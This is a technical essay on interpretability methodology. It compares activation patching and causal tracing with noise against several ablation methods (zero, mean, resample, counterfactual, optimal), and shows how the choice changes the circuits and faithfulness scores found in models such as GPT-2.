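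Heimersheim and Nanda start from the prompt "The Colosseum is in" and consider several second prompts to pair with it. Patching with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the network that deal with the landmark. Patching with an Italian version of the prompt locates where the network represents the language, but may miss fact recall entirely because both prompts rely on it. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" could reveal what determines which attribute the network recalls.

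The choice of which words to change matters just as much. In the IOI task, when Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the repeated name, patching single heads missed two of the three name mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output. It found heads that keep the name movers from copying the wrong name. When they instead replaced the first two names with random ones and left the third unchanged, they found all three name movers but none of the heads that guide them. Both results are valid, but they differ because the first change alters which name occurs twice, while the second alters the names themselves.

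Mueller and colleagues hold that the second input largely defines the task. For example, if it replaces a name with a random one, the experiment is about how the model chooses the right name over a random one, which is different from how it produces the right name.

### Tracing facts with noise

Before paired prompts became common, the best-known patching experiments used no second prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They corrupted each prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of real token embeddings. They then restored clean activations one place at a time. They called this method causal tracing.

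Over 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, from 27.0%. The discovery was an early site, at the last token of the subject around layer 15, where restoring a single running vector brought back 8.7 points. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which Meng and colleagues called unsurprising, since it is close to the guaranteed effect at the final position.

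Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of a single MLP had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at once. At the last token of the subject, this recovered up to 6.6 points for the MLPs and only 1.6 for attention. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

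The paper also checks whether the result depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Uniform noise, noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and noise on an extra token all gave similar results, generally with smaller effects. All of these checks used noise, and none gave the network a sentence about a different subject.

### Noise against another word

Zhang and Nanda made that comparison in 2023. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they assembled 145 pairs of prompts of equal length, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto, and used each prompt in turn as the clean one. They corrupted a prompt either with Meng and colleagues' noise or by swapping in the other subject, and then restored five adjacent MLP layers at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was hardly noticeable with the swapped subject.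 When they varied the number of adjacent layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with the swapped subject.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, they used 500 prompts, corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, and restored one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured effects by the logit difference, noise and word replacement detected the same seven heads, and noise detected one more, which belongs to the known circuit. The methods differed more when they measured effects by the probability of the right name. Noise missed two heads that word replacement detected, and detected three that word replacement did not.

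One of those three was head 0.10 (head 10 in layer 0), which appeared to hurt performance, although other evidence shows that it helps. On clean prompts it attends from the second "John" to the first, which marks the name as repeated. Zhang and Nanda found that this attention largely disappeared under noise, perhaps because a head in the first layer receives the noisy embedding directly. The head's effect also had the wrong sign when measured by logit difference, but it was smaller.

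They suspected that noise put the network off-distribution, so they examined the name mover heads. On clean prompts, these heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After word replacement, the heads behaved the same way but with the names' roles swapped. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on the original right answer and 0.21 on the other.

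The split alone is weak evidence of an unnatural state, because a network that has lost the information about which name occurs twice might divide its attention between the names even on an ordinary sentence. Zhang and Nanda's next experiment gives stronger evidence. They restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine what the name movers attend to. After word replacement, the logit difference recovered fully, with a normalised effect of 1.04. After noise, the effect was only 0.49 and the name movers' attention did not return to normal, so something else that the noise had disturbed was still affecting them.

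It is less clear that this explains the lower peaks in factual recall. When the corrupted prompt is about the temple, the rest of the network pushes the output towards "Kyoto", and the restored layers have to counteract that. Noise mostly removes information without supplying a coherent alternative. Restoring the same layers could therefore have a larger effect after noise even if the noise had caused no strange behaviour.

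Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and say they are not claiming that results obtained with noise are illusory or overly inflated. Noise also does not always give sharper peaks. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacing the numbers concentrated the effects up to four times as strongly as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one, the two methods detected mostly different heads, and those found by replacement matched earlier work much better.

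### What remains of the localisation claim

Meng and colleagues claim that the recall happens in MLPs, in the middle layers, and at the last token of the subject. The 2023 experiments weaken the claims about the layers and the token. The peak in the middle layers depends heavily on corrupting the input with noise, and partly on restoring several layers together. Zhang and Nanda also restored the MLPs one at a time and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. Under noise, the peak from restoring layers together was 1.40 times as high as the peak from these sums for three layers, 1.75 times for five, and 1.59 times for ten. The layers may work together, or restoring them jointly may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. In either case, the result applies to the block of layers, not to the central layer alone.

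How much larger the effect is at the last subject token than at the middle subject tokens depends on the measure. With word replacement, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect when measured by logit difference.

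*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the layer is not a fixed property of a fact. In GPT-2 XL, they traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. These are a few hand-picked cases, so they show that the traced layer can change, but not how often it does.

As a second line of evidence, Meng and colleagues showed that they could change a fact by editing the weights of a single middle-layer MLP. But an edit can succeed without altering where the network originally stored the fact. When Benz and colleagues edited Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany, "Germany" was already the leading candidate at layer 24, whereas the first sign of South Africa in the unedited model appeared at layer 39. They infer that the model handles the inserted fact differently from the original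 one. Editing layer 7, which causal tracing pointed to, gave much the same result as editing layer 17.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also finds the early site in all four models it examines, including models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. But it uses the same noise and restores several layers at a time, so it does not show how narrow the site would be with a real second prompt. The safest conclusion is that middle-layer MLPs at the subject's tokens contribute to recalling facts. There is no good evidence for singling out a particular layer or the last of those tokens.

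### Patching practice in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing words where possible and using noise only when no suitable replacement of equal length exists. Much later work on circuits follows this recommendation. Mueller and colleagues supply fixed second inputs for every example in their benchmark and use the logit difference, citing Zhang and Nanda for the choice. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) keeps the same fixed pairs so that entries are comparable. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) changes a fact or a rule in the prompt while preserving the prompt's format and length.

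The logit difference has an advantage over probability when the second input makes the correct answer unlikely. After word replacement in the IOI task, the probability of the original correct name averaged only 0.03. No head could lower it by more than that, and the detection threshold was −0.027. Head 11.10, which is known to work against the correct answer, scored −0.022 and was missed. The logit difference has no such floor, and it detected the head.

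Several studies from 2026 still use noise, especially those on factual recall, although Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used it much recently. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing* combines noise with a logit difference between the true answer and a chosen false one. *Trust, but Don't Verify* adds noise to an analyst's entire presentation, which has no obvious single word to replace, to see how the presentation influences a model's estimate.

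Some researchers now use more than one second input. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) swaps either the letter of the correct answer or its content, which helps to separate choosing an answer from finding its label. Others add control patches. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) copies an activation from a prompt that states a constraint into one that leaves it implicit. The patch counts as successful only if it shifts the decision by more than a preset threshold and has no comparable effect on a prompt without the constraint. The experiment also includes a control with shuffled source prompts, because an activation from any prompt might disturb the decision.

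A pair of prompts is easiest to construct when a single word captures the behaviour. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that for behaviours such as following instructions, changing the instruction may change the whole meaning of the task, and a single token's score may be too narrow to measure the result. Reward models, which score answers according to human preferences, are more convenient. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) uses the preferred and rejected answers to the same question as the two inputs, and the model's single score as the measure. The two answers usually differ in many ways, however, so patching between them can show that a component affects the score but not which difference it responds to.

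## Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Patching needs a well-matched second input, which many behaviours don't have. Researchers also often just want to know whether a component matters at all, rather than which difference it responds to. To find out, they ablate it by replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the input, and measure how much worse the network does. Later layers still need some value to compute with, so researchers use zero, an average or a value from a random input. These choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component, and researchers disagree about which one to trust.

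### Six replacement values

A(x) is a component's activation on input x, and f(x, a) is the network's output when the experimenter sets that activation to a. The ordinary output is f(x, A(x)). X′ is an input drawn at random, independently of x. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the usual ablations in these terms.

| Ablation | Output of the ablated network |
|---|---|
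| Zero | f(x, 0) |
| Mean | f(x, E[A(X′)]) |
| Resample | f(x, A(X′)) |
| Counterfactual | f(x, A(π(x))) |
| Counterfactual mean | f(x, E[A(π(X′))]) |
| Optimal | f(x, a*), where a* is the constant with the lowest expected loss |

In counterfactual ablation, π is a rule that turns each prompt into a matched neutral prompt without the information needed for the task. For IOI, the rule replaces the names with random ones so that no name occurs twice. Counterfactual ablation is therefore activation patching with a neutral second prompt.

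Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Resampling is total because the replacement is drawn independently of the input. Counterfactual ablation is only partial because the neutral prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement can still carry information about the input, such as its sentence template. The noise ablation in Meng and colleagues' causal tracing is also partial, since some of the original signal remains after the noise is added.

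An activation is the sum of its mean μ and a deviation δ(x) that varies with the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, points out that zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). For example, a head that outputs 5 on every input carries no information about the input. If a later layer subtracts that 5, mean ablation of the head correctly has no effect, but zero ablation breaks the network.

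*Thinking Sparks!* nevertheless uses zero ablation, partly because mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads in pilot experiments. This isn't a strong reason, since the larger differences under zero ablation could come from removing the constant part of each head's output. However, the paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

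Mean ablation also requires choosing which activations to average. Li and Janson average separately at each token position, because activations at the start of a prompt differ from later ones. But IOI prompts vary in length, and at the last position of the longest prompt the mean would just be that prompt's own activation. They therefore pool all the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

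### Averaging before or after the network runs

Mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the network once, which gives f(x, E[a]). Resampling runs the network on one drawn value at a time, and averaging the outputs over many draws gives E[f(x, a)]. The two results are equal if the output is a straight-line function of a, but generally not otherwise.

Two tiny networks show how much this can matter. In both, a is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the ordinary output is always 1, and the loss is the squared error.

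In the first network, y = a². The mean of a is 0, so mean ablation gives y = 0 and a loss of 1. Resampling gives 1 or −1, both of which square to 1, so the loss is 0. The output is correct whenever a has size 1, whatever its sign, and only the sign varies between inputs. The loss under mean ablation therefore indicates a contribution from a, even though the variation in a carries no information that affects the output.

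In the second network, y = a·s, where another component computes s, the sign of the input, and a normally equals s. Mean ablation again gives y = 0 and a loss of 1. With resampling, a matches s half the time, which gives y = 1 and no loss. The rest of the time y = −1 and the loss is 4, so the average loss is 2. Here the component does carry information, and resampling makes it look twice as important as mean ablation does.

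The second network's average output is 0 under both ablations. The losses differ because researchers normally average the loss over draws instead of computing the loss of the average output. For squared error, the average loss of a random output is the squared error of its mean plus its variance, which here is 1 + 1 = 2.

The factor of two holds whenever the output is linear in the component's activation, b + w·a with w fixed. Mean ablation changes the output by w(μ − A(x)), whose average square is w²Var(A). Resampling changes it by w(A(X′) − A(x)), whose average square is 2w²Var(A) because the two activations are independent draws. If resampling does about twice as much damage as mean ablation, the network need not rely on the component's variation in some subtle way, since a linear network would give the same result.

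### Causal scrubbing and the case for resampling

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argued for resampling as part of a method for testing whole explanations of a network. The researcher writes the explanation as a small causal graph and matches its nodes to parts of the network. For example, the explanation might be that activation A represents whether the first number in the input exceeds 3, B represents whether the second number does, D represents whether at least one of them does, and C is irrelevant.

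Such an explanation implies that certain swaps are harmless. On the input (5, 6, 7), it should be safe to replace A with its value on (8, 0, 4), whose first number also exceeds 3, and C with its value on any input. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes every swap the explanation allows, using randomly chosen source inputs. If the explanation is right, the loss should hardly change. Resample ablation of one component is the special case in which the explanation is only that this component does not matter.

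Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They scored explanations from 0%, the network's loss when each output is compared with a random label, to 100%, its ordinary loss. Two versions of their explanation scored 88% and 84%, and a more detailed version combining them scored 72%. For induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text, a simple explanation scored 35% and a revised one 86%. One of the researchers later said of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 72% could mean that the explanation lacks a few details or that it is wrong about something basic.

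The argument for resampling rests on what people mean when they say that a component doesn't matter for a behaviour, not on these scores. Redwood Research take the claim to be that the behaviour may depend on what the component's activations are generally like, but not on which activation belongs to the current input. People rarely mean the stronger claim that the activation has no effect at all, which would imply that one could replace it with an enormous number without changing the behaviour. Resampling tests exactly the weaker claim, because it keeps the distribution of the component's activations and breaks their link to the input. An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives three objections to zero and mean ablation.

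One objection to zero and mean ablation is that the component may never produce either value. For example, the mean of 1 and −1 is 0, and if a component's activations lie on a ring, their mean is in the empty middle. Training does not directly constrain what later layers do with such values. This objection is fair, though resampling has the same underlying problem. Each resampled value is natural by itself, but in y = a·s resampling can combine a = 1 with s = −1, a pair that no input produces.

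Another objection in the appendix is that the effects on measured performance are unpredictable. Its example is a network that predicts a number and has a component whose natural values don't affect the prediction on the data in question, though setting the component to its mean happens to raise the prediction. Suppose mean ablation adds 1 to the prediction and the right answer is 10. If the network would have predicted 11, ablation raises the squared error from 1 to 4, so the component appears useful. If it would have predicted 9, the error falls from 1 to 0, so the component appears harmful. Resampling avoids both mistakes here because it gives the component only natural values.

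Resampling can also mislead about performance. Redwood Research acknowledge that drawing two correlated terms independently shrinks the variance of their sum. Two identical noise terms with variance 1 have a sum with variance 4, but drawing them from separate inputs reduces that to 2. If the noise was hurting the network, resampling the terms separately improves performance, and an explanation that overlooked the correlation gets a higher score than it deserves.

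The last complaint is that zero and mean ablation remove variation that the network relies on. In the appendix's example, a network with three modules was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The network normally computes its answer from modules 1 and 2. When module 2 is off, it uses module 3 instead and does almost as well. Zero ablation of module 2 triggers this fallback (as does mean ablation, if the mean is zero), so the module appears to do nothing. After resampling, module 2 still seems to be working, so the network uses the wrong value from that module and performance drops.

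Li and Janson draw nearly the opposite lesson from dropout. A network trained with dropout has learned to treat zero as "no information", so in their view zero ablation accurately measures the loss of information in that network. They don't recommend retraining networks with dropout for this purpose, since that would change the network under study and encourage redundancy. I think both sides are right, because they are answering different questions. Resampling indicates that the network ordinarily uses module 2 to get its answer, and zero ablation indicates that it could do almost as well without that module.

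### Deletion and spoofing

Resample ablation removes information, but it also adds misleading information. Suppose a head copies the right name, "Mary", to the output of an IOI prompt, and the experimenter replaces the head's value with the one it had on a prompt whose answer was "Alice". The network loses one source for "Mary" and gains a push towards "Alice". Another draw would push towards another name. These errors do not cancel across draws, because the loss is computed separately for each run. How much they matter depends on the measure. A push towards "Alice" has little effect on the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", but it does affect a measure that covers the whole vocabulary.

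Li and Janson call the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information the activation carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the network process the input as if it were a different one. If the new value conflicts with the network's other activations, spoofing can instead make the network process the input unlike any it met in training.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. Deleting that information would lead a sensible classifier to give each label a probability of 0.5. Swapping in the other input's activation makes it confidently give the wrong label. The KL divergence measures how far the ablated network's probabilities are from the ordinary ones. If the classifier normally gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the divergence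 is 0.64 after deletion and 4.50 after a swap. Resampling picks the other input half of the time, so its average divergence is 2.25, about three and a half times that of deletion. If the classifier normally gives the correct label a probability of 1, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69, after deletion and infinite after a swap.

Spoofing can occur without leaving the natural distribution. If we replace the whole residual stream after some layer with its values from another input, the later layers receive a natural state but process the wrong input. Conversely, an unnatural combination of activations does no harm if the later layers treat the new value just as they would have treated the old one.

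This suggests that resampling is a good test of whether a component carries any relevant information, because swapping the values of a component that carries none should usually not increase the loss. In y = a², resampling correctly shows no effect, while mean ablation wrongly shows one. But resampling overstates how much a component contributes, because the loss includes errors caused by false information in the swapped values.

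### The constant that does least harm

Li and Janson want the measure. They ask how well the network could have done on a task without the component, with everything else left as it is. Their answer is to replace the activation with whichever constant does the least harm. Let L be a loss that compares the ablated output with the ordinary one, and define the average loss for a constant a as

g(a) = E[L(f(X, a), f(X, A(X)))]

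Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimises g. (They measure L by KL divergence, so the loss is 0 when nobody intervenes.)

No total ablation can achieve a lower expected loss. Suppose another method draws its replacement R from any distribution, independently of the input. Conditioning on R = a does not change the distribution of inputs, so the expected loss given R = a is g(a). The method's overall loss is therefore E[g(R)], an average of values of g, which cannot be below the minimum g(a*). The proof covers zero and mean ablation, which use constants, and resample ablation, but not counterfactual ablation, whose replacement depends on the input.

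In the network with y = a², setting a to 1 or −1 is optimal and gives a loss of 0. In the network with y = a·s, setting a to a constant c gives an output of c for half of the inputs and −c for the other half. The average loss is ((c − 1)² + (c + 1)²)/2 = c² + 1, which has its minimum of 1 at c = 0. Optimal ablation thus gives the same loss as resampling in the first network, where a carries no relevant information, and the same loss as mean ablation in the second, where resampling would insert false information.

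The mean is always the best constant if the loss is squared error and the output is linear in the activation, with coefficients that are independent of the activation. Li and Janson regard optimal ablation as an extension of mean ablation to networks where these conditions do not hold. They also describe a version that allows several constants and picks the best one for each input. With two constants, 1 and −1, the loss in the second network falls to 0, which shows that the component only has to supply one of two values.

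### Results on indirect object identification

Nobody can solve for a* algebraically in a real network, so Li and Janson started from the mean and adjusted the constant by gradient descent. They applied all six ablations to every head and MLP of GPT-2 small, one component at a time, on IOI prompts, and measured the loss gap, which is the increase in loss that an ablation causes.

| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
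|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, a better constant avoids about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and more than four fifths of the damage from resampling. Li and Janson attribute all of this excess to spoofing, because the optimal constant carries no more information about the input than the other replacements do. This is nearly true by definition, since any damage that a better constant can avoid counts as spoofing. That includes the damage zero ablation does by removing a fixed offset, which most people would not call false information.

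The calculation for a linear network seems to help explain the gap between mean ablation and resampling. The KL divergence is roughly quadratic for small changes, so resampling should do about twice as much damage as mean ablation. The two median shares, 33.0% and 17.7%, differ by a factor of 1.9, but this is only a rough check because medians of ratios do not divide exactly. By average loss gap, the factor is 1.4.

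Li and Janson treat agreement with counterfactual ablation as a sign of quality because they consider counterfactual ablation the best earlier method when a good neutral prompt exists. Optimal ablation agrees with it most closely and needs no neutral prompt. But counterfactual ablation is itself an imperfect standard. For the median component, its loss gap is close to that of optimal ablation, but its average loss gap is more than eight times as large. A minority of components must account for most of that difference. They may well include heads that copy names, since the neutral prompt gives these heads the wrong names to copy.

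Li and Janson applied the same idea to causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL, they replaced the embeddings of the subject's tokens with a learned constant instead of adding noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the final token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no block of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% after noise. For blocks centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was only 1.7%, compared with 7.0% after noise. The peak is high partly because they trained the constant to make each restoration work as well as possible. That training cannot explain the lower recovery for other blocks, so the sharper contrast between layers is probably real.

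### Is the best constant a natural one?

Gradient descent looks for any constant that lowers the loss, whether or not the component ever produces it. It could therefore find a value that makes the rest of the network solve the task in a new way. The second small network needs only one more term to make this possible:

y = a·s + max(0, a − 1)·(1 − a·s)

In ordinary runs a is never above 1, so the extra term is 0 and the output is unchanged. But if an experimenter sets a to 2, the output is 1 for both signs of the input. The optimal constant is now 2 and its loss is 0, so the component counts as unimportant under optimal ablation, even though the output depends on it in every ordinary run. The proof that no other constant has a lower loss still holds, but it only covers what the network could do without the component and doesn't show how the network computes its output in ordinary runs.

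Gradient descent would not find this constant if it started from the mean. The loss is c² + 1 for any c up to 1, so it rises in both directions from 0 and the search stays there. Starting from the mean thus gives some protection in practice, but the resulting constant may not be optimal. Li and Janson also restrict a head's constant to directions in which the head can write. And since the constant is the same for every input, it cannot itself give the network information about which name to choose.

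They concede that optimal ablation may elicit mechanisms that the network did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. But on the IOI task, other heads took over when Wang and colleagues disabled the ones that copy the right name, so this kind of redundancy evidently survives training. A small loss under optimal ablation is therefore good evidence that the network can perform the task without a component's information, but weak evidence that it normally does so. The risk of eliciting unused mechanisms grows when researchers tune constants for hundreds of components together, as they do when evaluating circuits.

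### Comparisons on trained networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting units of an image classifier to zero did less damage than setting them to their mean, the reverse of the result for GPT-2 small. A likely reason is that units in such classifiers output exactly zero whenever their input is negative, so zero is a common value for them, while the mean may be one they seldom take.

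*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposed peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. To find that value, the method sorts the neuron's recorded activations into narrow bins and takes the centre of the fullest bin. With a random half of the neurons in its attention heads ablated, the language model Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 51.3% of the time under peak ablation, 49.7% under mean ablation and 48.0% under zero ablation, compared with 60.1% without ablation. The three methods perform about equally well because most of these neurons have activations distributed roughly symmetrically around zero, so the peak and the mean are both near zero.

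Resampling did far worse, with accuracies between 17.9% and 27.0%. However, Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement activations from random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model, whereas causal scrubbing draws them from the dataset under study. Their results are therefore evidence against resampling from unrelated inputs more than against resampling in general. An exception was RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words. With 90% of its neurons ablated, resampling from random tokens had the lowest loss, 11.3. The ranking means little there, because every method left the model worse than guessing uniformly among its roughly 50,000 tokens, which would give a loss of about 10.8.

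Zero and mean ablation can agree closely when researchers ablate larger sets of components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared them on five language models and six tasks, removing the heads and MLPs that attribution methods had picked out for each task. At their main setting, the accuracy drops under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97. For sets of individual MLP neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the attribution method. The sets differed greatly in how much damage they caused, which makes a high correlation easier to get, and the two ablations did not agree in every case. Still, the paper's general conclusions held under both.

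Other work finds larger differences when the task is to search for the important components. In *TinySQL* (2025), which studies models that write database queries, circuits found with zero ablation clearly beat random ones, while those found with mean ablation were smaller and did little better than random. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods that do well when tested by patching do much worse under zero ablation. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits chosen by counterfactual ablation outperformed those chosen by mean or optimal ablation, which scored about the same. However, they evaluated all the circuits by counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found that way, and they did not follow Li and Janson's recommendation to learn the optimal constants together with the circuit.

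In the most direct recent comparison of mean ablation and resampling, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) ablated the 12 mixing blocks of MambaVision-T, an image classifier that combines attention with another way of passing information between parts of an image. Across 50,000 images, the two ablations ranked the blocks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation for seven blocks and significantly less for none. Kousar and Zia attribute this to the size of the change, which is about √2 times as large under resampling. This matches the variance calculation, because doubling the average squared change makes its typical size √2 times as large.

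They then tested whether the damage from mean ablation depended on the information removed. Mean ablation adds a vector to a block's output, equal to the mean minus the current value. As a control, they shuffled the vector's entries before adding it, which kept its size the same but meant it no longer cancelled what the block computed. In MambaVision-T, the shuffled vector did almost exactly as much damage as the real ablation. Averaged over blocks, the difference in accuracy was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points, while the average damage was 0.34 points. The drop in accuracy from ablating a block in this model therefore reflects the network's sensitivity to changes at that point more than it reflects the block's contribution.

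The control does not always match the ablation. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, their effects differed significantly in seven of twelve layers. In the first layer, the shuffled vector lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and the real ablation by only 1.4. In MambaVision-T, the attention blocks do contribute together. Ablating all six at once lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled vectors that preserved the alignment between blocks.

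## How the ablation method changes the circuit that is found

Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 of the network's 144 heads, so a test of it replaces the outputs of the other 118 at once. When so many outputs are replaced, the choice of ablation method can decide whether the circuit passes the test, even if that choice hardly matters when ablating a single component.

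### Scoring a circuit

Wang and colleagues calculated the score, called faithfulness, by dividing the logit difference that remains after the ablation by the logit difference of the full network. For the IOI circuit, it was 87%, or about 3.1 out of 3.56.

Many later studies first subtract a baseline. If m(C) is the score with only the circuit intact, m(M) the score of the full network and m(∅) the score with everything ablated, then

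faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose these three scores are 3.0, 3.5 and 1.0. The circuit keeps 86% of the logit difference by the first method and 80% by the second. The second figure is lower because the network still slightly favours the right answer when everything is ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) pairs the second measure of faithfulness with a completeness score, which uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the network. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0. A higher completeness score means other parts of the network can do some of the task without the circuit.

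### Components and connections

Ablating component A replaces its output for every later component. Ablating the connection from A to B replaces A's output only in B's input, so every other component still receives A's ordinary output.

For example, let A = 1, B = 2A and y = B − A, so that y is normally 1. Zeroing the whole component A gives y = 0. Zeroing only the connection from A to B gives y = −1, and zeroing only the connection from A to the output gives y = 2.

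Suppose someone claims that the circuit is A → B → output. A test that ablates components outside the circuit has nothing to ablate, because A and B both belong to it, so the score is 100%. A test that ablates connections outside the circuit removes the direct connection from A to the output, and the score is 200%. The second test is stricter and shows that the claimed circuit omits a connection with the opposite effect on the output.

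### The IOI circuit under other ablations

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating components. They replaced the output of each component outside the circuit with its mean at the same token position over prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They had about seven such prompts per template.

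In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other choices. When they ablated connections at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well above 100%. They found this concerning because this version of the test best matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed. As in the small example, a score above 100% suggests that the circuit omits connections between its own heads that, on balance, lower the logit difference.

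Resampling scored lower than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for components. The score also rose steadily as more prompts were included in the mean. Both results probably occur because a mean over a few prompts retains traces of their particular names, and resampling is equivalent to taking the mean over a single prompt.

The circuit's score also depended on whether researchers averaged over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full network's. Suppose the network has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 98%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit.

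Scores for single prompts varied widely under any one method. The middle half of them spread over as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The outliers probably come from prompts on which the full network gives the two names nearly equal probability, so they are weak evidence about the circuit. The spread of the middle half, however, means that the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts.

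Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits. They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

### A compiled transformer

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 small, so a disagreement between two tests is hard to settle. Miller and colleagues therefore used transformers whose weights come from a compiler, which translates a short program into a network that carries it out exactly.

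One of these programs outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It uses only two components, an MLP that marks whether each character is an "x" and an attention head in the next layer that averages the marks. The head identifies earlier characters by their position numbers, which it gets through a direct connection from the input. Whether that connection counts as part of the circuit depends on the ablation method.

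Suppose the experimenter resamples the connection by running the network on "axbx" but giving the head the direct input from "xxab". The head gets its information about characters from the MLP, so it uses only the position numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the direct input. These are the same for both strings, so the output does not change, nor would it for any other pair of inputs of this length. Resampling therefore shows the connection to be dispensable.

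If the experimenter sets the connection to zero, the position numbers disappear. The head can no longer tell earlier characters from later ones, and the output is wrong, so zero ablation shows the connection to be necessary. (Mean ablation agrees with resampling if one averages separately at each position. Averaging over all positions would give every character the same number and break the network.)

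This had already made some algorithms that search for circuits automatically look less accurate than they were. Conmy and colleagues had tested three of them, all based on resampling, against a reference circuit that included the position connection, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues removed that connection from the reference and adapted two of the algorithms to score connections instead of components. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

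### What each ablation asks

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." Their own example shows that two different circuits can both be correct. Anyone can read the program, and nobody disputes what the head does with the position numbers. Zero ablation identifies the connections that carry anything the program needs, while resampling identifies those that carry something that differs between inputs. The circuits are answers to different questions, so researchers who know which question they are asking can say which circuit they want.

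Likewise, in a language model, the activations that replace those outside the circuit still supply some information, and the circuit has to supply whatever else the task requires.

| Replacement for everything outside the circuit | What it still supplies | What the circuit must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | Everything the task needs, including fixed offsets |
| Mean over general text | What all text has in common | How the network recognises the task and how it solves it |
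| Mean over prompts for the task | What these prompts have in common | Whatever depends on the particular prompt |
| Values from a paired prompt | What the two prompts share | Whatever depends on the difference between them |

Researchers who study IOI usually want to know how the network chooses "Mary" over "John", not how it handles English grammar or works out that a name comes next. Mean ablation over prompts for the task is practical here because it leaves those last two abilities in place, so the circuit need not include them. Unlike resampling, it also doesn't insert a specific wrong name.

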